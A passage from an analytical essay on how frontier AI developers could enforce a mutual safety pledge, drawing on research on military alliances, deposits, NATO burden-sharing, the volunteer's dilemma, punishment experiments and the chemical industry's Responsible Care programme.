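Each developer could deposit money that it would forfeit if it committed a lapse. An independent body would hold the deposit and rule on the breach, so this penalty would not depend on whether rivals were willing to impose it. In the example with false findings, the pledge's expected penalty of $1.92 billion fell just short of the $2 billion gain. If each developer also deposited $500 million and was certain to forfeit it after a finding, the expected penalty would rise to 0.4 × ($4.8 billion + $0.5 billion) = $2.12 billion, enough to deter the lapse.

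If the members relied on deposits alone, each would have to hand over more than $5 billion. That would be a lot even for Google, and a smaller developer might not be able to raise it. A bank guarantee would tie up less cash. The members could also set deposits in proportion to revenue, although a small company may gain as much from a lapse as a large one.

The second kind of deposit would punish members that fail to respond. The cloud company in the earlier example would keep its promise only if breaking it cost more than $800 million. If it stood to forfeit a $900 million deposit by continuing to serve the offender, it would do better to cut the offender off. This kind of deposit is the closest equivalent to tying hands, and it directly addresses the weakness that ruined the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy, where the members best placed to hurt the offender faced no penalty for holding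 back.

Developers must deposit the money before any breach, and whether they lose it must not depend on a political vote. The European Union's rules on government deficits originally allowed finance ministers to demand a deposit from a country that persistently overspent, and later to turn it into a fine. But the ministers had to vote for each step, and in November 2003 they suspended the procedure against France and Germany, two of the largest members, before demanding a deposit from either. If developers had to vote on whether a member loses its deposit, they would probably be just as lenient with Google or OpenAI.

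The members must also decide who receives the money. If it went to the offender's competitors, they would profit from every false finding. It would be safer to compensate the victims or pay for safety research that no member controls.

Automatic penalties leave less room to stop when something goes wrong, which is the drawback Fearon identifies in tied hands. A false finding would trigger a forfeit just as surely as a true one. The body holding the money could reduce this danger by waiting for an appeal before paying out. If appeals stopped half of the responses to false findings and none of the others, the figure in the original example would rise from $1.92 billion to $2.16 billion, and the pledge would again deter the lapse without a larger penalty.

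### Choosing the response

The formula treats the response as a single penalty on the offender, but a response also affects the other members and the public. Developers could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | Who pays for it | Does it add danger? | Will members carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing one's own safeguards | Mostly the public, though the offender loses its lead | Yes | Very likely, because they profit from it |
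| Withdrawing shared benefits | The offender and the members that supply it | Only if members also withhold safety help | Doubtful when the offender is a good customer |
| Taking a deposit | The offender | Very little | Very likely, if an independent body holds the money |
| Pausing together | Everybody, and usually the leader most | It reduces danger inside the group but may help developers outside it | Unlikely, because every member loses |

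A release clause allows companies to relax their own safeguards. It works by reducing the offender's gain *G*, because a company that skipped a test to get ahead loses its lead once the others skip theirs.

As in Gan's model, the threat to race is believable only if racing is better than holding back. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to people who favour racing, a country whose rival races to build AGI gets 2 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so it will race.

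Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, because racing increases the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including war and loss of control over AI. If they are right, a race might leave both countries with less than 0. A country that understood this would rather hold back than race, so its threat to race would no longer be believable. The same applies to companies. The developers most likely to respond to a lapse by dropping their own safeguards are those least worried about the danger, and the public has the most reason to fear their response.

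Withdrawing shared benefits puts more of the burden on the offender. Members could stop selling it computing power, remove its models from their products or end joint research. But they should keep sharing warnings about flaws and threats, just as they would keep helping the offender contain an incident, because it would be easier to attack without those warnings.

The strength of this response also depends heavily on who supplies whom. A cloud provider or chipmaker can seriously harm a developer by cutting off supply, but a competitor that sells it nothing can only express disapproval. Developers that have few dealings with one another would have little to withdraw, so a pledge among them would need deposits that a member forfeits if it lapses.

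A forfeited deposit is the most precise of the four responses, since it takes money from the offender and leaves everyone else's safeguards alone. It could do indirect harm if a company short of cash cut its safety staff to make up the loss. Members could forbid such cuts, but the rule would be hard to check. A temporary ban on releasing new models would avoid this problem, although a company might then push for a finding of breach just to delay a competitor.

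A joint pause penalizes the careful members along with the offender. If five developers stop work for a month and each loses $1 billion, the group loses $5 billion to impose a $1 billion penalty on the offender. A pause makes more sense when the lapse has revealed that every member's models share a dangerous ability and the members need time to deal with it.

Governments could also deter one another by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, consider a world in which countries keep AI development slow this way. The main attraction of this arrangement is that it would require little cooperation. But each country would need to see what the others were building and be able to damage it, and security at the AI projects would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. Barnett and Scher also rate the resulting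 risk of war as high. For companies, sabotage would also be a crime, so they are better off with penalties that the offender agreed to in advance.

### Whether alliances deter attacks

Military alliances offer about two centuries of evidence on whether promised responses deter attacks. Political scientists have compared countries with and without defence pacts and still disagree.

The best-known study supporting deterrence is by Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds, who examined defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a summary from Rice University, reports that countries became less likely to be attacked after joining a defence pact, and no more likely to attack others. Leeds had reported a similar deterrent effect in 2003. Based on the later study, Leeds suggested that joining NATO, as Georgia then hoped to do, would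 make war between Georgia and Russia less likely.

Researchers who study whether alliances deter attacks usually make two observations for each pair of countries in each year. For France and Germany, one records whether France attacked Germany, and the other whether Germany attacked France. The researchers then test whether attacks are rarer when the potential victim has allies, after controlling for factors such as distance and military power.

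Whether alliances appear to deter conflict depends heavily on which ones a study counts. Johnson and Leeds left out secret pacts, since a promise nobody knows about can't deter anyone. They also left out alliances that would not apply to the particular attacker, and counted one-sided pacts only for the country that could expect help. Williams skipped most of these steps in a simpler test for the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, which covered 1816 to 2014, and found no significant relationship between defensive alliances and conflict in either direction. Williams suspects that the crude measure hid a real effect, and that researchers would learn more by asking when alliances deter than whether they do.

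Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, used a different design. They took ten-year periods in which some countries formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often countries were in conflict before and after that year. They covered defensive alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 and separated wars from lesser disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another without starting a war.

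Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* summarises results showing that new alliances were associated with more disputes and wars before 1945. After 1945, they were associated with fewer disputes but no difference in the number of wars. This fits a theory that alliances can alarm a rival, which then arms itself and finds allies of its own, until a minor quarrel becomes a war.

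The main difficulty is that countries tend to form alliances when they expect trouble. Suppose 100 countries have hostile neighbours and 900 have peaceful ones. Each of the 100 has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked within ten years, which a defence pact would cut to 10 per cent. Each of the 900 has a 1 per cent chance. If only the threatened countries sign pacts, about ten of them will be attacked, along with about nine of the others. The countries with pacts will be attacked at ten times the rate of those without, even though the pacts halved their risk.

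Comparing a country before and after it signs removes some of this bias, but not all, because the threat may have been growing when the country decided to sign. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but acknowledge that they did not fully succeed, so they do not conclude that alliances cause conflict.

Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding survives many of the changes that Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* then re-analysed both teams' data and argued that both datasets included cases that can't distinguish deterrence from provocation. With those cases removed, alliances seem to deter when the countries involved have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and to provoke when they do not. A new alliance may surprise a country more if it had no quarrel with the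 members.

Other studies suggest that some alliances deter better than others. *Do birds of a feather deter better?* (2025) finds that, from 1816 to 2011, countries were less likely to become targets if their allies were culturally similar to them. Its explanation is that similar countries write rules suited to their common interests and settle their own quarrels more easily. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that less reliable alliances prevent fewer disputes, as the formula predicts when *r* is low. It also finds that disputes involving unreliable alliances are less likely to escalate. A challenger that confronts a reliable alliance probably knows what it is facing and wants something badly enough to fight.

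The evidence makes it somewhat more likely than not that public, relevant defence pacts deter attacks, but the estimated effect varies too much with the choice of method to give a dependable number. This evidence applies most directly to a defence pledge. Alliances could provoke outsiders by making them feel threatened. A sanction pledge would carry less of this risk because the offender has agreed to the rules, but the offender also knows the other members well, including which of them need its business.

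### How often allies keep their word

Alliance research can measure *r*, the chance of a response, more directly than any other part of the formula. Researchers look for wars that should have triggered an alliance and count how often the allies kept their promises.

Storm reports that the first studies of whether allies keep their promises, in the 1980s, found that they did so only 27 and 23 per cent of the time. But those studies counted alliances that never required anyone to fight, such as pacts to consult. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell looked at what each treaty required and when it applied, and found that allies had kept 74.5 per cent of their promises between 1816 and the end of the Second World War. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also puts the rate at about 75 per cent.

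Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the rate at which allies kept their promises fell to 50 per cent overall and 41 per cent for defence pacts. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent, which fits six kept promises out of the 43. If so, allies kept 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61 per cent, and their record was much worse after 1945.

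In the newest estimate, which falls between the earlier ones, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, 2025) put the share of alliances that members fulfilled when war called them into action at about two-thirds over two hundred years. They also find that reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially for alliances with more than two members. A few closely related cases account for the low figure for these larger alliances, so it may not reflect a general rule. But developers should still take it seriously, because their pledge would also have several members.

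The table shows the outcome of the first worked example for each value of *r*, assuming no false findings. The company still gains $2 billion from the lapse.

| Estimate | Years covered | Promises kept | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816 to 1945 | 74.5% | $2.2 billion | Yes |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | About 67% | $2.0 billion | Only just, if at all |
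| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816 to 2003 | 50% | $1.5 billion | No |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816 to 2003 | 41% | $1.2 billion | No |

If the chance of a false finding is 10 per cent, deterrence in the example requires a response rate above 83 per cent, which is higher than any of these estimates. Developers who expected to be about as reliable as military allies would need a penalty of well over $6 billion or much better detection. They would also have to consider how *r* changes as more companies join.

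These rates may be too pessimistic for companies, because cutting off a customer only costs money, while going to war can kill thousands of people. But they could also be too optimistic. An ally that abandons a partner may be attacked next, whereas a developer that quietly keeps selling to an offender might suffer only bad publicity.

#### What counts as keeping a promise

The low figures after 1945 also depend on how researchers count. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann require an ally to fight in the war, and in the data they use, a country counts as having fought only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops. By that standard, the 830 crew members who flew NATO's radar patrols over the United States after 11 September would not have been enough on their own. The attack itself would not appear in the data, because a terrorist group carried it out and the data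 cover only wars between states.

By this measure, the United States kept none of its alliance promises between 1945 and 2003. But Storm finds only five cases in that period where it might have owed an ally military help, and most are hard to judge. For example, the United States had promised to defend both Honduras and El Salvador, so when they fought a short war in 1969, it could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other.

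In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. The Americans sent warships, escorted supply convoys part of the way and provided missiles, but did not join the fighting. China failed to take the islands. A researcher who counts a promise as kept only if the ally fights would record this one as broken, although the help may have been just what Taiwan needed. Storm argues that researchers should measure degrees of support and read each treaty more closely, since in most American treaties the parties promise only to "act to meet the common danger".

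A developers' pledge could avoid this argument by stating exactly what each member must do. If it promised only "appropriate measures", one company might cut off the offender's computing power while another issued a press release, and both could say they had complied. Neither an observer nor a company deciding whether to lapse could then work out *r*.

### The promises that nobody tests

Even a perfect count of broken promises would give a misleading value for *r*. A promise that everyone believes may never be tested, because it deters attackers. Weak promises attract more challenges, so failures are overrepresented in the record.

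Suppose that 80 out of 100 alliances are strong and 20 are weak. Members of the strong alliances would help 95 per cent of the time, and members of the weak ones 40 per cent. Attackers can roughly tell them apart, so they challenge only four of the strong alliances and ten of the weak ones. On average, allies will help in about eight of these 14 cases, or 56 per cent, while the average across all 100 alliances is 84 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the wars would badly underestimate how reliable the alliances were.

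The falling success rate after 1945 may partly reflect a change in which alliances attackers chose to challenge, and this effect could be large. According to Storm, only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a war that counted as a test, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. Five of the 19 American defence alliances were tested, and NATO was not one of them.

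The same problem affects studies of crises. Fearon (2002) describes a long debate that began when Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 crises in which one country threatened force to protect another, and judged that the threat had worked in 34 of them. The count leaves out every country that never started a crisis because it believed the promise. The countries that did start one either doubted the promise or wanted something enough to risk war, so even a very effective alliance could have a mediocre record in crises.

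An untested promise isn't necessarily strong. Nieman and Gibler point out that countries in peaceful regions rarely have to help their allies and so have few chances to break their word. They argue that this explains why democracies look like better allies than other countries, since many democracies are in peaceful regions. As with NATO in the Cold War, a record without broken promises can't show whether anybody wanted to attack.

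Developers could learn more about their own pledge than historians can learn about NATO's. They could run drills, which would serve a similar purpose to NATO's exercises. An auditor would announce a fictional lapse, and each member would show that it could carry out its response within a few days. The drills would show whether members had the necessary contracts, staff and legal approval, although a company might behave differently when real money was at stake.

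Penalising small lapses as well would be a better test. If a member submitted a safety test a week late, it might forfeit $5 million, and the others might have to suspend a minor joint project with it until the test arrived. Such lapses would be common enough to produce a useful record of responses. If members responded to all of the first 20, and the cases were independent, an outsider could be 95 per cent confident that they respond to small lapses at least 86 per cent of the time. That is above the 83 per cent required in the example, but members that reliably punish a late submission may still hesitate when the offender is their largest customer and responding would cost them a billion dollars.

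## Free-riding on safety and on enforcement

A member that hesitates to punish its largest customer may also hope that another member will do it first. This is second-order free-riding, where a company keeps the rules itself but leaves the burden of enforcing them to others. For example, a developer might run every test it promised but do nothing when a rival skips one. In ordinary free-riding, a company takes too few precautions because it benefits from everyone else's.

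### Why the largest ally pays the most

In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade NATO's other members to spend more on defence. They concluded that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that this answer disappointed RAND.

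*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats deterrence as a public good. Once an alliance deters an attacker, every member is safer, including any that paid nothing. Protecting one more country usually costs the others little. Each government buys defence only until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that government, and ignores the benefit to its allies.

Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values an extra unit of defence at $12 billion, minus $1 billion for every unit already protecting it. Little Atlantis is half the size and values each unit half as much. A unit costs $4 billion. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy eight units and Little Atlantis four. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys eight, and Little Atlantis buys none, because a ninth unit is worth only about $2 billion to it. That unit would be worth about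 $6 billion to the two countries together, so they end up with too little defence, and Big Atlantis pays for all of it. The split is less extreme in practice, because a government that has already given up a lot for defence becomes less willing to buy more.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few countries, removing one can change the result a lot. The correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States and rises to 0.73 without Portugal.

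Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 allies but spent 7.7 per cent of its GNP on defence, mainly because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Countries have less reason to free-ride when their spending also serves purposes of their own, as Portugal's did. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may have larger forces, since each also arms against the others.

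Later researchers questioned the model's other simplifications. *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* (Boyer, 1990) lists four assumptions behind it: defence is a pure public good, allies decide without consulting one another, they produce only one such good, and all are equally efficient at producing it. In 1980 Todd Sandler and John Forbes found that the link between an ally's size and its burden had weakened during the 1970s. They attributed this to NATO's shift from threatening nuclear retaliation towards using conventional forces, which mostly protect the country that fields them. In 2014 Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs that the link had returned in the 2000s.

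#### NATO spending today

The United States still pays more than its share. In 2025 it had 52 per cent of the allies' combined GDP and made about 60 per cent of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). But the largest allies no longer spend the largest shares of their income. NATO estimates reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) put Lithuania at 5.33 per cent of GDP this year, Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92, Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65, all above the American figure. The first four border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Greece has long armed itself with Turkey in mind. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected this, since a country close to the enemy may value defence more than its size suggests.

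NATO's spending targets also show how much a promise can achieve without a penalty for breaking it. Defence ministers agreed on a guideline of 2 per cent of GDP in 2006, and the allies' leaders adopted it in 2014 (NATO, 2026). *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three allies that met it in 2014 and seven in 2022. By 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a lot of American pressure, 28 of the 31 allies with armed forces had met it. Most members kept the promise only once they were frightened, though the promise itself may have helped.

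Working from earlier estimates, CSIS had counted all 31. The German broadcaster DW reported that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania were among ten countries that filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent. Official data later put those three at 1.86, 1.57 and 1.48 per cent. A developer that promised to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety would have the same reason to report a figure just above that share, so an auditor should check what it actually spent.

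The allies have since set a higher target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core defence, though Spain obtained an exemption. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that five allies are on course to reach the core figure this year.

Developers would also have to agree on what each owes. Zeckhauser compares two villages that are overgrazing their common pasture. In one, four farmers have four sheep each and the pasture can feed twelve, so each farmer gives up one sheep. In the other, the farmers own different numbers and breeds of sheep, and one has an elephant. Each proposes the rule that suits him, they never agree, and the pasture fails. Frontier developers are more like the second village. A company with a lot of computing power but modest AI revenue would want to base contributions on revenue, while a company that rents its computers from others would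 probably prefer to base them on computing power.

### Total effort and the weakest contributor

The harm from free-riding depends on how people's efforts combine. In NATO's case, one ally's tanks can roughly replace another's. But Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some public goods depend on whoever contributes least. He imagined an island where each family maintains the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the height of the lowest stretch.

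Suppose five developers score their safeguards from 0 to 10, and their shared protection is the average of the five scores. Raising its score by one point costs a developer $20 million, and each point of shared protection is worth $30 million to every developer. A developer that improves by one point alone raises the average by a fifth of a point. It would spend $20 million to gain $6 million, so it doesn't improve. If all five improved by one point, they would together spend $100 million and gain $150 million.

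If shared protection equals the lowest score among the developers, the incentives are different. A developer at 7 whose rivals are all at 8 gains $30 million by spending $20 million to catch up. It has no reason to free-ride, because nobody else's effort can replace its own. But if one rival is stuck at 3, the others gain nothing from staying at 8, which is the reasoning behind the release clauses. Members of such a group need the threat of a penalty less than they need reassurance that the others will keep up.

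Small groups find this reassurance more easily. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, players chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned more when the lowest choice in their group was higher. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. The few frontier developers would be closer to the pairs, at least in number.

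AI safety includes both kinds of good. Protection against deliberate misuse depends mostly on the weakest contributor, while the danger of losing control of a model is closer to a total, because each careless company adds to it. Safety research is what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where only the best effort counts. If one company discovers how to detect a deceptive model and publishes the method, every company can use it.

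A sanction pledge is therefore most useful against loss of control, where each developer is tempted to save money whatever its rivals do. Against misuse, the stronger members might do better by helping the weakest. In the example, raising the weakest member from 3 to 8 costs $100 million and is worth $150 million to each of the other four. They could easily split the cost, although other members might then wait for help too. None of this helps if the least guarded model belongs to a company outside the pledge.

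### The developers' case for cooperating

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. They argue that these reasons are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge a model's safety, much of the harm falls on other people, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Competition weakens them further. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster and gets ahead of its rivals, they cut theirs to catch up. The companies may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous models.

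The companies might therefore all prefer an agreement to be careful. Whether a company keeps the agreement depends on the payoffs and on how much it trusts the others. The table shows hypothetical payoffs for one of two developers.

| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 10 | 2 |
| It is careless | 12 | 5 |

This developer does better by being careless whatever the other company does, so no amount of trust would make it careful. Suppose a pledge subtracts 4 from a developer's payoff if it is careless while the other is careful. That payoff falls from 12 to 8, and the developer does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other will be too. If the penalty also applies when both are careless, the payoff in that case falls from 5 to 1, and the developer does better by being careful whether or not it trusts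 its rival.

A release clause removes the penalty in the bottom right-hand corner, which makes a pledge easier to sign. But the pledge then works only among companies that already trust one another fairly well. Askell and colleagues warn that trust is hardest to sustain among close competitors, because each has more to gain from betraying the others.

Their argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. They acknowledge that it may not be, since companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case. Many AI researchers do want to avoid harming people, and over a thousand of them signed the July letter on pacing.

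Even a perfectly enforced pledge would leave out some worthwhile precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm to the public. Without it, five developers would each bear $15 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguard would therefore save them only $75 million in total, so if they care only about profit, they will leave it out of their pledge. A pledge can solve the problem that developers create for one another, but the public needs a government to represent its interests.

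### Leaving the response to somebody else

Once the members have confirmed a lapse, one of them has to respond. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but each would rather someone else did. Neighbours who hear a burglar alarm at night face this dilemma.

Suppose *n* members could respond to a lapse. If at least one of them does, all *n* gain *b* each, because the pledge survives and others are less likely to lapse. A member that responds gives up *c*, which is less than *b*. For simplicity, one response is enough to impose the full penalty on the offender.

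A member that responds gets *b* − *c* for certain. A member that waits gets *b*, unless all the others wait too. If each member waits with probability *q*, the chance that the other *n* − 1 all wait is *q*^(*n*−1). The members are in balance when responding and waiting are equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

This gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). Nobody responds if all *n* members wait, which has probability *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

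As the group grows, each member becomes less likely to act, so the chance that anyone responds falls even though there are more possible volunteers. The table assumes that responding costs a member 40 per cent of what a response is worth to it. It applies the results to the earlier deterrence example, where a company gains $2 billion from a lapse and loses $6 billion if the members respond, and where the members catch half of all lapses and make no false findings.

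| Members of the pledge | Possible responders | Chance that each responds | Chance that anyone responds (*r*) | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.84 | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 0.71 | $2.1 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 9 | 11% | 0.64 | $1.9 billion | No |

Deterrence holds with up to seven members, though only just at seven, and fails with eight. If careful developers also face a 10 per cent chance of a false finding, it holds with three members and fails with four. A group that admits more companies covers more of the industry, but it may deter none of them unless it changes its rules.

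The simplest remedy is to name a responder in advance. The offender's largest supplier might have to act first, or the members could take turns. A member that knows nobody else will act gains *b* − *c* by responding, so it will respond without any threat, but only if *c* is less than *b*. The cloud company in an earlier example would lose $1 billion by cutting off an offender and valued the deterrent effect at $200 million, so it would not volunteer even if it were the only candidate.

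In such cases, members need a penalty for failing to respond. If every member that stays idle pays a fine larger than *c*, responding is better for each member whatever the others do, and *r* rises to 1. A smaller fine also helps. One of half *c* would raise *r* among nine responders from 0.64 to about 0.84, enough to restore deterrence in the table.

The fine needed to make a member act depends on what it expects the others to do. When nobody else could act, a $900 million deposit was enough to make the cloud company respond, because by staying idle it would also have lost the $200 million benefit. If it expects another supplier to act, it keeps that benefit either way, so only a fine above $1 billion will work. Fining every company that stays idle is also wasteful, because nine companies then respond when one would be enough. The members would do better to fine only the company whose turn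 it was to respond.

#### Who would levy the fine

Each member would rather leave the job of fining an idle member to another. In NATO, the largest ally has taken it on. CSIS reports that in June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made America's "annual NATO dues" conditional on other countries meeting their spending targets. If this refers to the US contribution to NATO's common funds, it is about 15 per cent of €4.6 billion, or roughly €700 million a year. The Pentagon has more leverage through its troops in Europe. *US defense review presses NATO allies* (Cook, 2026) reports that about 80,000 remain there and that the depth of further cuts will depend on how well the allies take over their own conventional defence.

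Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the largest ally could credibly threaten to withhold its contribution unless the others paid more. That ally values the alliance's strength most, so it would lose most by carrying out the threat, and an enemy might exploit the gap before anyone could repair it. The recent rise in European defense spending suggests that pressure can still work, although fear of Russia makes it hard to tell how much the American threats added. Withdrawing troops to punish allies also weakens the deterrent that all members are supposed to fund. A leading developer that threatened to drop its safeguards unless the others did more would have the same problem.

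The largest AI company might itself be the idle member, so an independent body that already holds the members' deposits is a better choice of enforcer. Its staff would be paid to collect fines and would lose no customers by doing so. The members would still have to fund this body, and some might try to avoid paying, but annual dues are easy to collect in advance and small compared with the cost of cutting off a major customer.

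### When punishing a rival is profitable

So far, responding to a lapse has cost the responder money, but some developers would profit from responding. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country usually loses if an ally falls to the enemy, so alliances try to keep their members and recruit more. A company with only a few competitors gains when one goes bankrupt. In this respect, frontier developers are much more like competing firms than allies.

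If responding is profitable, every member wants to do it, which solves the volunteer's dilemma. But profit also encourages false findings. In the deterrence example, suppose all members respond every time, so *r* is 1, but their eagerness raises the chance of a false finding from zero to 20 per cent. The expected extra penalty for a real lapse is then (0.5 − 0.2) × 1 × $6 billion = $1.8 billion, which is too small to deter one. Deterrence fails once the chance of a false finding passes about 17 per cent. A careful developer would also lose an average of $1.2 billion to false findings, so it would be foolish to join.

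The members that profit from a penalty are often not the ones needed to enforce it. A month's ban on an offender's best model might bring a competitor $300 million in new business and cost the offender's cloud provider $400 million. The competitor would press for the ban. The provider could enforce it by cutting off computing power, but would look for reasons to delay. Google could be in both positions with Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's and run partly on Google's computers.

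Members could reduce the profit they make from penalizing a competitor by relying on deposits instead of bans, and they could reduce the risk of false findings by leaving verdicts to an independent body. Some profit would remain, because customers would move to the other companies after a public finding against one of them. An agreement among competitors to cut one of them off might also be an illegal boycott.

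### Whether people punish at their own expense

In laboratory experiments, people punish free-riders more often than purely selfish people would. The best-known example is *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), in which groups of four played for real money. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4.

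In half of the rounds, players could then see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce that person's earnings. When the same four people stayed together, they contributed an average of about 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17 with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, the averages were roughly 4 and 11.5. Players in the reshuffled groups would probably not meet the people they punished again, so they could hardly expect to profit from the better behaviour that followed.

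In an earlier experiment, published in 1986, Toshio Yamagishi let players pay for punishment together. Players in 48 groups of four could contribute to a shared project, and some groups could also pay into a separate fund for penalising whoever contributed least. This made punishment itself a public good. People who said they distrusted others gave less to the project but more to the punishment fund. Contributions to the project rose most when the penalty was large compared with what players had paid into the fund. This is encouraging for a pledge among rivals, because companies that don't trust one another may be the most willing to pay for an enforcement body.

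Punishing would be harder for developers than it was for the players, who knew exactly what everyone had contributed and owned no stake in the people they punished. Much of the players' punishment also seems to come from anger, whereas a company's board has to justify the expense of punishing to shareholders. Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that players in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, often punished those who had contributed generously. Punishment did little to raise contributions in those cities.

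#### A model of voluntary safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models punishment in a race where two AI developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff in each round. A developer that skips them avoids this loss and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings.

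If the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the developers are better off taking the risk. Above about 78 per cent, each chooses safety without encouragement. Between those two figures, they would do better if everyone developed safely, but they end up developing unsafely because doing so helps them win the race.

Before the race, the two developers can agree to be safe. If one breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down but also loses some speed itself. The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some refuse to commit and openly take risks, some commit and then cheat, and some commit and punish cheats. Others commit and stay safe but never punish cheats, and Han and colleagues call them second-order free-riders.

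When punishing slows the punisher only a little and the cheat a lot, developers that commit and punish dominate the lower part of the middle range, and unsafe behaviour falls sharply. When it slows both companies equally, some cheats survive. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Han and colleagues also find that punishing only those who break a promise works better than punishing everyone who takes risks, because it leaves developers free to move fast where the danger is low.

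Like a release clause, the punishing strategy keeps a developer careful only with a partner that has also committed. In the model, this drives out developers that refuse to commit, because they can't exploit a careful rival. In reality, the public would be exposed to two careless developers instead of one.

The model also counts a disaster as a loss only to the developer that caused it, which is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can fall in the range where risk-taking is desirable. If the model included harm to everyone else, much of this range would probably disappear, and so would much of the case for not punishing uncommitted developers.

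The main model has only two players, so it can't be used to test the volunteer's dilemma. Only the victim of a broken promise can punish the cheater, so the victim can't wait for someone else to do it. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more players but leave larger agreements to future work. Second-order free-riders could matter more in those agreements. As long as nobody cheats, they earn exactly as much as the punishers, so they can spread unnoticed until too few members are willing to punish a cheater.

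### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a safety pledge with almost no enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care. Every member had to sign the programme's principles and follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

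The industry's reputation was a public good, and it probably depended heavily on the worst member, since another Bhopal would have hurt careful companies too. But in the early years members mostly reported on their own progress, and the association does not appear to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

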